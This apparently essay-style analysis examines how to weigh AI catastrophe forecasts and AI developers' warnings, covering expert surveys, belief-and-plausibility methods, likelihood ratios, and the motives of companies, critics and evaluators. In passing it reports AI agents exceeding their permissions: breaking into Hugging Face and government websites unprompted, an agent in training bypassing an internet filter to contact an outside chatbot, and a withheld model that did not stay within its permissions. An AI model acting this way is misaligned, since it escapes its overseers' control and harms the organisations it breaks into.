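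Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than those who did. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues surveyed. AI Impacts acknowledges criticism of its surveys but says in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

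The answers also depend on wording. Portfolio reports that surveyed researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The two questions sound alike, and the people who ran the survey aren't sure why the answers are 56 years apart. Another result may be more useful for the security dispute. About 70% of respondents thought that dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with fewer than half for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

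*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a smaller study, set both a deadline and a threshold. In late 2025, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions about 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things went on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. That sum is about ten times the cost of NotPetya, so an outcome could count as catastrophic and still be far from extinction.

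One way to check these answers for consistency is to combine them. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 85%. The risks in the study overlap, so the combined figure should be lower, perhaps much lower. But anyone who cites the separate figures should be able to give a combined estimate too.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters (generalists with an unusually good record on short-term questions) and the public. It asked all three groups about the length of software task, in hours of human work, that AI can complete 80% of the time. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert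 predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The median expert gave a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

The institute first described another of the panel's figures as a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The figure is therefore a predicted share of votes, and it would be the same if every expert were certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid" and most would choose something else.

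Forecasts about the end of 2026 can be checked soon. If the panel underestimated AI progress, its dates for later milestones are probably too late as well. We would learn much less about the accuracy of anyone's estimate of catastrophe, which also depends on whether people lose control of powerful systems and how governments respond. A forecaster can underestimate how fast the technology will improve and still overestimate the harm it will do, or the reverse.

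Agreement between sources can also mislead. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers' answers. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, so a chatbot's answer of 10% shouldn't count as a second opinion.

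### The argument that governments should ignore these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state must justify restricting what people may do, and that a probability by itself is not a justification. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They identify three ways a forecaster could provide such evidence, and argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

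An insurer can predict a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but a forecaster has no such records for extinction by AI, because nothing like it has ever happened. People have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes replace past cases in estimating a risk. No one has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from physics how often to expect a large one. But AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has reliable equations for either.

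That leaves personal judgement. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The most worried quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while the least worried quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer.

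They argue that a good record of predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating the probability of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling the two apart by their scores would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

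They also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule has an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure does better to guess high. They conclude that governments should not use these numbers to justify restricting AI development, and should instead choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

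One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a confident forecast, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. The reader also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Both points seem right. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, a government can't justify treating it as 0.01%.

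The argument about track records is also weaker than it looks, because an overall score is the wrong way to check whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose she gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events. If 1% is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens, so if none does, she has probably been exaggerating. This check doesn't validate estimates of extinction, since her skill with ordinary rare events might not carry over.

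Another reader strengthened the essay's case by pointing out that an estimate of asteroid risk assumes nobody tries to divert the asteroid, so it shows what could be gained by trying. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A single probability of doom therefore doesn't show what any policy would change. A government needs two estimates for that, one with the policy and one without. The 272 experts in the study gave similar estimates. With practical safety measures in place, the number of risks they put above 10% fell from 18 to five, though weapons and cyber attacks were still among the five.

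The essay is about extinction, and much of it doesn't apply to the more ordinary threats in this dispute. Criminals have attacked many hospitals, for example, so forecasters have past cases to learn from. Even for loss of control, the evidence has grown since July 2024, because OpenAI's agents have broken into another company without being told to. This gives forecasters a first case for one step in the argument, although a break-in is still very far from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check.

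### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that a single probability is a poor way to describe this kind of risk. He proposes asking experts for more numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and have to estimate how likely the next roll is to show a star.

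You know that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this belief. Two sides are blank, which leaves four that have a star or might have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. The gap between the two, 3/6, is your ignorance about the unseen sides. If you had to give a single probability, you might assume that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the three you have seen, and say 1/3.

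The die involves both randomness from the roll and ignorance about its sides. Probability handles randomness well. Computer break-ins are common enough to collect statistics on, so Lohn thinks probabilities often suit them. For catastrophes caused by future AI, most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. He cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The figure is precise, but nobody knows how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to a model.

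To apply the method to AI, an analyst divides an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to 1: the case for catastrophe (C), the case against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. His starting point is an earlier study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a "sceptical" group put it at 0.1%. He shows what these figures could mean:

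| | For (belief) | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 33% |
| Concerned, with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Concerned, with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 25% |
| Concerned, with the same belief as the sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |
| Sceptical, with the same belief as the concerned | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |

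The second and third rows give the same probability, but a minister should react to them differently. In the second, the expert has a lot of evidence, and most of it is reassuring. In the third, she has hardly any evidence and can rule out almost nothing, so research might change her mind completely. In the last two rows, the groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet the groups could find the case for catastrophe equally strong and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, since nobody asked them.

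The table also shows a weakness in the method. Lohn's formula assumes that what we don't know resembles the little we do. If the analyst split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the third row would give 50% instead of 25%. When ignorance is nearly total, the probability depends far more on this choice than on any evidence, which is a good reason to report the ignorance separately.

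It also matters when an analyst combines several experts' views. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If they are ignorant about the rest, each has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. Their combined belief is then 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32%, which is higher than either expert's own, and the plausibility is 100%.

But perhaps the first expert is 85% confident that there will be no catastrophe, and the second 80%. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 29% is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 3% and plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%. The same estimates of 15% and 20% can produce a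 combined belief of 32% or of only 3% to 4%, depending on what the experts meant by the probability they didn't assign to catastrophe.

Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, the second expert adds little, and Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. This is a problem in AI safety, where many experts know each other's arguments well.

Lohn acknowledges the limits of this approach. The rules for combining experts' judgments can give paradoxical results. An expert's figure for belief is still a guess, and forecasters have had more practice at guessing probabilities. Plausibility is also high for anything that nobody has evidence against, so an alien landing might score well. A high plausibility can show that a threat needs investigation, but not that it is likely.

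Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. He suggests that officials keep asking experts for a probability, then ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. If someone had asked Hubinger, Irving and Williams those questions, the public would know much more about why their numbers differ.

### Estimating losses from scenarios

Insurers often have to put a price on events that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a similar approach for frontier AI. Some people would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do.

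An underwriter assessing the risk to hospitals might start with two scenarios (the numbers are invented). In the first, a gang disables one hospital for a week, which has a 20% chance of happening in a given year and costs $50 million. In the second, malware spreads through hundreds of hospitals, which has a 0.5% chance and costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year from the first and $50 million from the second. Although the second scenario is 40 times less likely, it accounts for most of the expected loss, so measures that stop malware from spreading may be worth more than measures that protect a single hospital.

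A critic can challenge any of these figures separately, and hospital records would help settle some of them. The method works less well for threats without such records. It also leaves out scenarios nobody thought of, and an expected loss in dollars means little for a scenario in which humanity ends.

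## How much weight to give a developer's own warnings

Anyone assessing the risk from frontier AI has to get much of the data from the companies that sell it. Only OpenAI knows how its unreleased models behave in its tests, and only Anthropic can see most of what its customers do with Claude. When these companies call their products dangerous, a listener has to decide how much weight to give the warning. President Trump seems to give it none. On 14 September 2026 he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

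A speaker's motive can be a reason to give less weight to testimony that outsiders can't check, but it doesn't show that an argument is wrong. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that billionaires fear a ruthless superintelligence because they have unconsciously modelled it on their own companies. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the Pentagon's budget may resemble a black hole, but this doesn't settle whether black holes exist. Chiang may have been right about the billionaires, but their psychology has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

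Testimony is different because the speaker's word is the evidence. One way to identify it is to imagine the same claim coming from an anonymous stranger. A working exploit would be just as convincing, since anyone can run it, but a stranger's report of a secret experiment would be worth very little. Many warnings combine testimony with evidence that anyone can check. In September Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Anyone can check the public trends behind that forecast. If it also depends on what he has seen of Anthropic's unreleased models, that part is testimony.

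### What the companies might gain

The simplest suspicion is that developers use warnings to promote their models, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how powerful it is. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column written around the time of the Mythos Preview announcement, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". It cites studies dating back to the 1940s that found speakers can be more persuasive if they admit the weaknesses in their case. *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026) reports that Michael Burry, an investor who foresaw the 2008 housing collapse, calls the recent warnings "hype and puffery".

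Marketing explains some warnings better than others. A company makes its product look good by announcing that the model finds flaws experts have missed, but not by admitting that its agents broke into another company. Few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its limits. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the companies to a salesman whose microwave paralyses the buyer's family and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

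Some people also suspect that the companies want to change the subject. Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI team leader, told the Associated Press that talk of future threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of surveillance, warfare or the environmental cost of data centres. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also calls fears of extinction a "distraction", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*. But he objects that they have no basis in science, and isn't asking for more attention to data centres.

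The most common charge is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown brokered by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Vice President JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when AI companies begged the government to regulate them, according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*.

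AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that audits and federal assessments require lawyers and compliance staff, which the largest companies can easily afford. It also argues that the proposed rules would not fix what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI had turned off safety systems and failed to contain its agents. This second argument is weaker, because an auditor could inspect how a company isolates its tests. The cost to small developers is a concern, but it depends on how the law is written. A law that applied only to developers with very large training budgets would burden the leading companies but not smaller ones.

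A reader can test for regulatory capture by looking at which clauses a company supports and which it opposes. On 8 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills. If it had wanted regulation all along as a barrier to competitors, it would have had little reason to oppose the bills in the first place. It may instead have come to expect regulation anyway, which would give it good reason to help write the rules.

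The last alleged motive is to raise money on the stock market. Olson reports that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion from a listing that would value it at $2 trillion. According to the Los Angeles Times story, the companies saw the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed to raise money. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, thinks they are also trying to win over the politicians who might gain power in the November midterm elections.

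Investors may not like the warnings, though. Markets around the world dipped on the Monday after four AI companies endorsed a possible pause. Huang had already complained in January that doom-laden messages scare investors away, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*. A critic who says the warnings are motivated by the share price needs to say whether they are supposed to raise or lower it.

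The accusations also conflict, since Sacks and Trump can't both be right about the same rules. Sacks thinks the companies would profit from regulation, while Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump also said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he sees at least some danger in what the company makes.

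### Alexander's three replies

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the stories about advertising, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

His first point is that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey, in which 72% of respondents, whom he describes as mostly academics, wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio turned to activism, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google to warn about the dangers.

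This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the worry, but weaker evidence that outsiders worry as much as insiders, because Alexander gives no figures comparing the two groups. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned, and several of Alexander's other examples came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news outlets decide who counts as an expert.

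Gary Marcus argues that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster will begin, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses his point. A virologist's opinion on the danger of an engineered virus should probably count for more than a programmer's, whoever employs them.

Alexander's second reason is that some leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. His best example is Dario Amodei, who took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said in an interview that he hoped to get rival organisations to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international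 body. So Amodei cannot have invented his call for coordination to help with a share sale in 2026.

But someone can be both sincere and self-interested. Gavin Baker, a technology investor who opposes Amodei's proposals, said that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Amodei's business. The Prospect article argues that the industry spent years cultivating a myth of its own genius and now seems to believe it. A sincere person can more easily notice the arguments that suit his company, or prefer the remedy that burdens it least. Alexander's own history of OpenAI also shows both attitudes in one company. Hedley recalled that when he presented his plan, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and win. One leader's sincerity therefore doesn't settle why a company acts as it does.

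Amodei's long record makes him more believable, but it also makes each new warning less informative, which Alexander doesn't mention. If Amodei has been giving this warning since 2013, he would probably have given it in 2026 whatever his company's latest tests had shown. But anything new he cites, such as the Hugging Face break-in, deserves attention, and other people can examine it for themselves.

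The third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Smith's example of the microwave salesman supports this, and so does a national poll that the blogger Zvi cites in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The poll, taken in the autumn, found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. Zvi adds that AI companies discourage their employees from speaking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure. That would be odd if the companies wanted to spread the idea, though less odd if they wanted to spread it in their own words.

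Even so, this is the weakest of the three replies. A message that frightens voters may still impress investors, and a company whose warnings had ruined its business would be unlikely to be valued at $2 trillion. Industries have asked for regulation before. Goble calls this an old tactic and argues that a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist. Alexander's reasons work well against the claim that the warnings are entirely fabricated, but they do little against Goble's more modest claim.

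In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who sincerely warned of imminent superintelligence gave AI companies free publicity, helped to make them rich and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. If he is right, the companies benefit from the warnings even when the speakers want to stop them. That is a reason to phrase warnings carefully, but it is not evidence about whether they are true.

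### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

The distraction charge also has a version that doesn't depend on motives. Perhaps talk of catastrophe draws attention away from existing harms whatever anyone intends. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote this argument out in steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

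1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies frame the public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

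Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. Executives are prominent in the debate about AI risk, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed several on current problems such as deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues also cite earlier research that found interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased.

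They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, so a sceptical reader may want to check the examples, which is easy because laws and funding totals are public.

The examples are also old. They show that talk of extinction didn't crowd out other concerns in 2023 and 2024, when there was much less of it than in September 2026. Overall attention may not be fixed, but a legislature's time is limited, and lawmakers sometimes trade one kind of protection for another. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft federal law that would strengthen the rules for frontier AI and, in exchange, override many state laws on AI. If those include laws against deepfakes or biased hiring software, people harmed today would lose protections in return for safeguards against future catastrophes.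 Bargains like this are where to look for evidence that talk of extinction distracts from other concerns.

The security dispute also doesn't divide cleanly into present and future harm. Criminals already use AI to break into computers, and better models may let them do far more damage. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put weapons and cyber attacks among the most important risks, along with false information and the concentration of power. Rules on who may use a hacking model would apply to extortion today as well as to a possible catastrophe later. Shoker's example of military AI is harder for the companies to answer, because safety tests before a public release would do little to limit how armed forces use a model.

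### People who play the risk down

Critics who ask what Anthropic gains from its warnings should also ask what Nvidia gains from reassuring people. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, and that scaring people was irresponsible. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that demand for the chips that run large AI models has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion. Huang has also said that AI leaders who warn of doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026).

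When the interviewer asked why Americans should trust him, Huang said Nvidia's success depended on its products being deployed safely. That may be true, but Amodei could say the same about Anthropic. A company usually loses more from a disaster than it gains from hiding the risk, but tobacco companies hid the risks of smoking for decades because most of the harm fell on other people.

Huang and Amodei both have commercial interests, but these don't refute their arguments. Huang thinks that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised access are enough, and that companies shouldn't be able to use a "doomsday narrative" to escape them. A lawyer can assess the first claim without considering Huang's interests. The second is a good warning about any bill that offers companies immunity in return for audits.

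Other people who play down the risk also have something to lose. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, favour open models, which new regulation might restrict. Trump has struck deals with AI companies and relies on the industry for much of the recent economic growth. *The LLM Mirage: Economic Interests and the Subversion of Weaponization Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) is about how commercial pressure can also affect security rules more directly.

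Companies that warn about AI also have customers to reassure. Asked about its motives, OpenAI told the Associated Press that people want to know AI is being developed safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". In 2024 whistleblowers alleged to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A developer may therefore exaggerate the risk from AI in general while understating the risk from the products it sells. Its general warnings and its claims about its own safeguards need to be assessed separately.

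### What a warning is worth in numbers

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, a listener turns her belief into odds and multiplies:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company's new model could do severe harm. If the company is twice as likely to issue a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, a warning raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. The table also starts from 20%. All the figures are invented.

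| What the company does | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, with something to gain | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| Stays silent, though it had something to gain from a warning | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 12.5% |
| Warns, as it would have done in any case | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Does something it would rarely pay for otherwise | 20% | 2% | 10 | 71% |

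A company's self-interested warning is still evidence if the company is more likely to give it when the danger is real. Its silence is then evidence against the danger. Someone whose worry grows by the same amount whether or not the company gives a warning isn't learning anything from the company.

The third row applies to reassurance too. If Huang would say "0%" whatever the evidence, his saying it gives a reader no reason to change their estimate of the risk. No evidence could change the mind of someone who literally believed 0%, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio in the formula is still zero.

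The last row describes a costly signal, which is an expensive act that a company would be unlikely to carry out if what the act signals were untrue. If the company would have done the same thing for another reason, the chance in the third column rises and the likelihood ratio falls, however expensive the act was.

Repeated warnings can also mislead, because companies that are following another company's lead may add almost no new evidence. Suppose three companies with the same motives issue the same warning, and a listener gives each warning a likelihood ratio of 2. If each company had separate evidence and decided independently, she would be right to multiply the ratios to get 8, which raises her estimate from 20% to 67%.

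### The pauses and the shelved model

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models in late September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

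A developer that delays training can lose ground to close rivals, so these pauses are better evidence of concern than an essay. But OpenAI had just let its agents break into another company. Under the scrutiny that followed, a firm would probably stop and fix its systems even if it thought the wider danger was small, as a factory does after an accident. The August pauses were also short, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra four days after the last of them ended. Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for what stopped, which weakens the evidence because they can't easily check how much the companies gave up.

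We also risk counting the same evidence twice. The break-in is already a good reason to worry about AI agents. Since it largely caused the August pauses, the pauses add only a little more evidence, namely that the people who had seen the internal records took the break-in seriously.

In late September OpenAI also decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), this was because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* treats the decision as a sign that the largest AI companies have admitted they might have a problem.

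OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is strong evidence that the model had a serious fault, because companies rarely abandon a finished product a month before launch. It is much weaker evidence that frontier AI threatens the public. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the model even if it would have done nothing worse than delete someone's files. The likelihood ratio might be 10 for the first claim and 2 for the second.

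### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

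*Follow the Power*, in the partisan newsletter amuse, presents David Sacks's objections to the attention Coxon received. The Wall Street Journal's story appeared about 18 minutes before Coxon's own post, so somebody must have briefed the paper. Advocates of AI regulation spread the post within minutes, and some of their organisations receive money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone.

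None of this makes Coxon wrong, and people who resign in protest often talk to a reporter first. Sacks has a better point when it comes to evidence, because Coxon produced no documents and revealed no hidden incident. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered, "No, not yet." His warning was mostly a forecast, so the weight it deserves depends mostly on how good his judgement is.

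If an employee gives up millions by resigning from an AI company over the danger, that is good evidence that he believes what he says, but it may be much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Suppose 60% of people in his position would come to believe in the danger if it were real, and 30% would if it weren't, because AI companies attract people who already worry about it. Even if only a believer would make such a sacrifice, his resignation is just twice as likely if the danger is real. A listener who had put the probability of danger at 20% would raise it to about 33%, however much money the employee gave up.

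The number of people who could have resigned also matters. In another invented example, the companies have 5,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving with a public warning if the danger isn't real and a 2 in 1,000 chance if it is. At least one such resignation is then over 99% likely either way, so a single resignation is almost no evidence of danger. The total is more informative. Exactly ten resignations would be about seven times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, while exactly five would be evidence against it. But real resignations aren't independent, because colleagues persuade each other, and this makes the total less informative. Robert O'Callahan, who left Google's AI chip work soon after Coxon's resignation because he thought AI was progressing too fast, may have been partly following Coxon's example.

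Coxon is a much better witness on what his colleagues think. He worked with them, and others have since said similar things, including Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but calls his account of what people inside the two companies think plausible. On this evidence, the fear inside the companies is real, even if it turns out to be mistaken, and that is hard to reconcile with Trump's word "hoax".

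### Checking instead of trusting

If outsiders could examine the models and records, people's motives would matter much less. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's testing centre, told the Associated Press that nobody was quite sure what "embedded evaluators" meant, and asked whether they could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Andrew Strait, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, pointed out that AI has no universal testing standards like those for restaurants, financial services or aviation.

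The evaluators have interests of their own. Olson reports that many AI safety organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff, accept free use of the models for their research, or take money from funders who worry about extinction. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible evaluator, and sceptics in the industry object to what Olson calls a "laundry list" of financial and personal ties between the two. Stosz has an interest too, since he now works for Transluce, an evaluation group that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. More funding may also come from AI developers' staff, because Leicht expects share listings to make many safety-minded employees rich enough to fund causes they care about.

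Government inspectors wouldn't depend on the companies for money, but they would answer to politicians, and Trump has already called the danger a hoax. Industry bodies have a poor record in technology. Olson cites Meta's Oversight Board as an example and considers it largely toothless. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues that self-regulation isn't enough in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

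An evaluator with a conflict of interest can still be useful, depending on what it reports. The next table also uses invented figures and starts from the same 20% chance that a model is dangerous.

| Evaluator | Reports danger if it is real | Reports danger if it isn't | Belief after an alarming report | Belief after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with full access | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
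| Depends on the developer for work | 20% | 2% | 71% | 17% |
| Depends on donors who fear AI | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |

An evaluator that depends on the developer rarely raises an alarm, so readers learn a lot from an alarm and very little from a clean report. Transluce's work for OpenAI was therefore a reason to take its finding more seriously when it revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. If an evaluator's donors are worried about AI, readers learn more from a clean report than from an alarm.

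Access matters as much as independence. An evaluator who sees only the tests a company selects may honestly report that everything looks fine. An audit contract should therefore specify who chooses the evaluator, which logs and unreleased models the evaluator can examine, and whether the company can delay or veto publication. If every qualified evaluator has ties to one side or the other, the company could give the same logs to two evaluators whose funders prefer opposite answers.

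## Finding what the two sides disagree about

Two evaluators could read the same logs, write honest reports and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The first might expect criminals to get hold of it within a year, while the second expects the safeguards to work. More logs of past events wouldn't resolve their disagreement about the future.

The labels for the premises of the hospital warning also apply to disagreements. Two sides can disagree about facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values, and what settles one kind of disagreement often doesn't help settle another.

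| Kind | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Do most hospitals install security updates within a month? | Collecting the data |
| Forecast | Will anyone release a free model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by the end of 2027? | Writing both predictions down, then updating them as evidence comes in |
| Causal claim | Do safeguards stop criminals, or just send them to another model? | A test for which the two sides expect different results |
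| Definition | Has a model "acted on its own" if someone gave it a goal but not a target? | Replacing the phrase with what each side means by it |
| Value | Is faster medical research worth a small chance of catastrophe? | Negotiation, or a vote |

People often try to resolve a disagreement in a way that doesn't address its cause. If a company thinks medical research justifies some risk and a critic doesn't, the company can publish more test results without changing the critic's mind. Disagreements about definitions are usually the easiest to resolve, so it makes sense to check for them first. For example, two people can argue about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face "went rogue" before discovering that they agree about everything the agents did.

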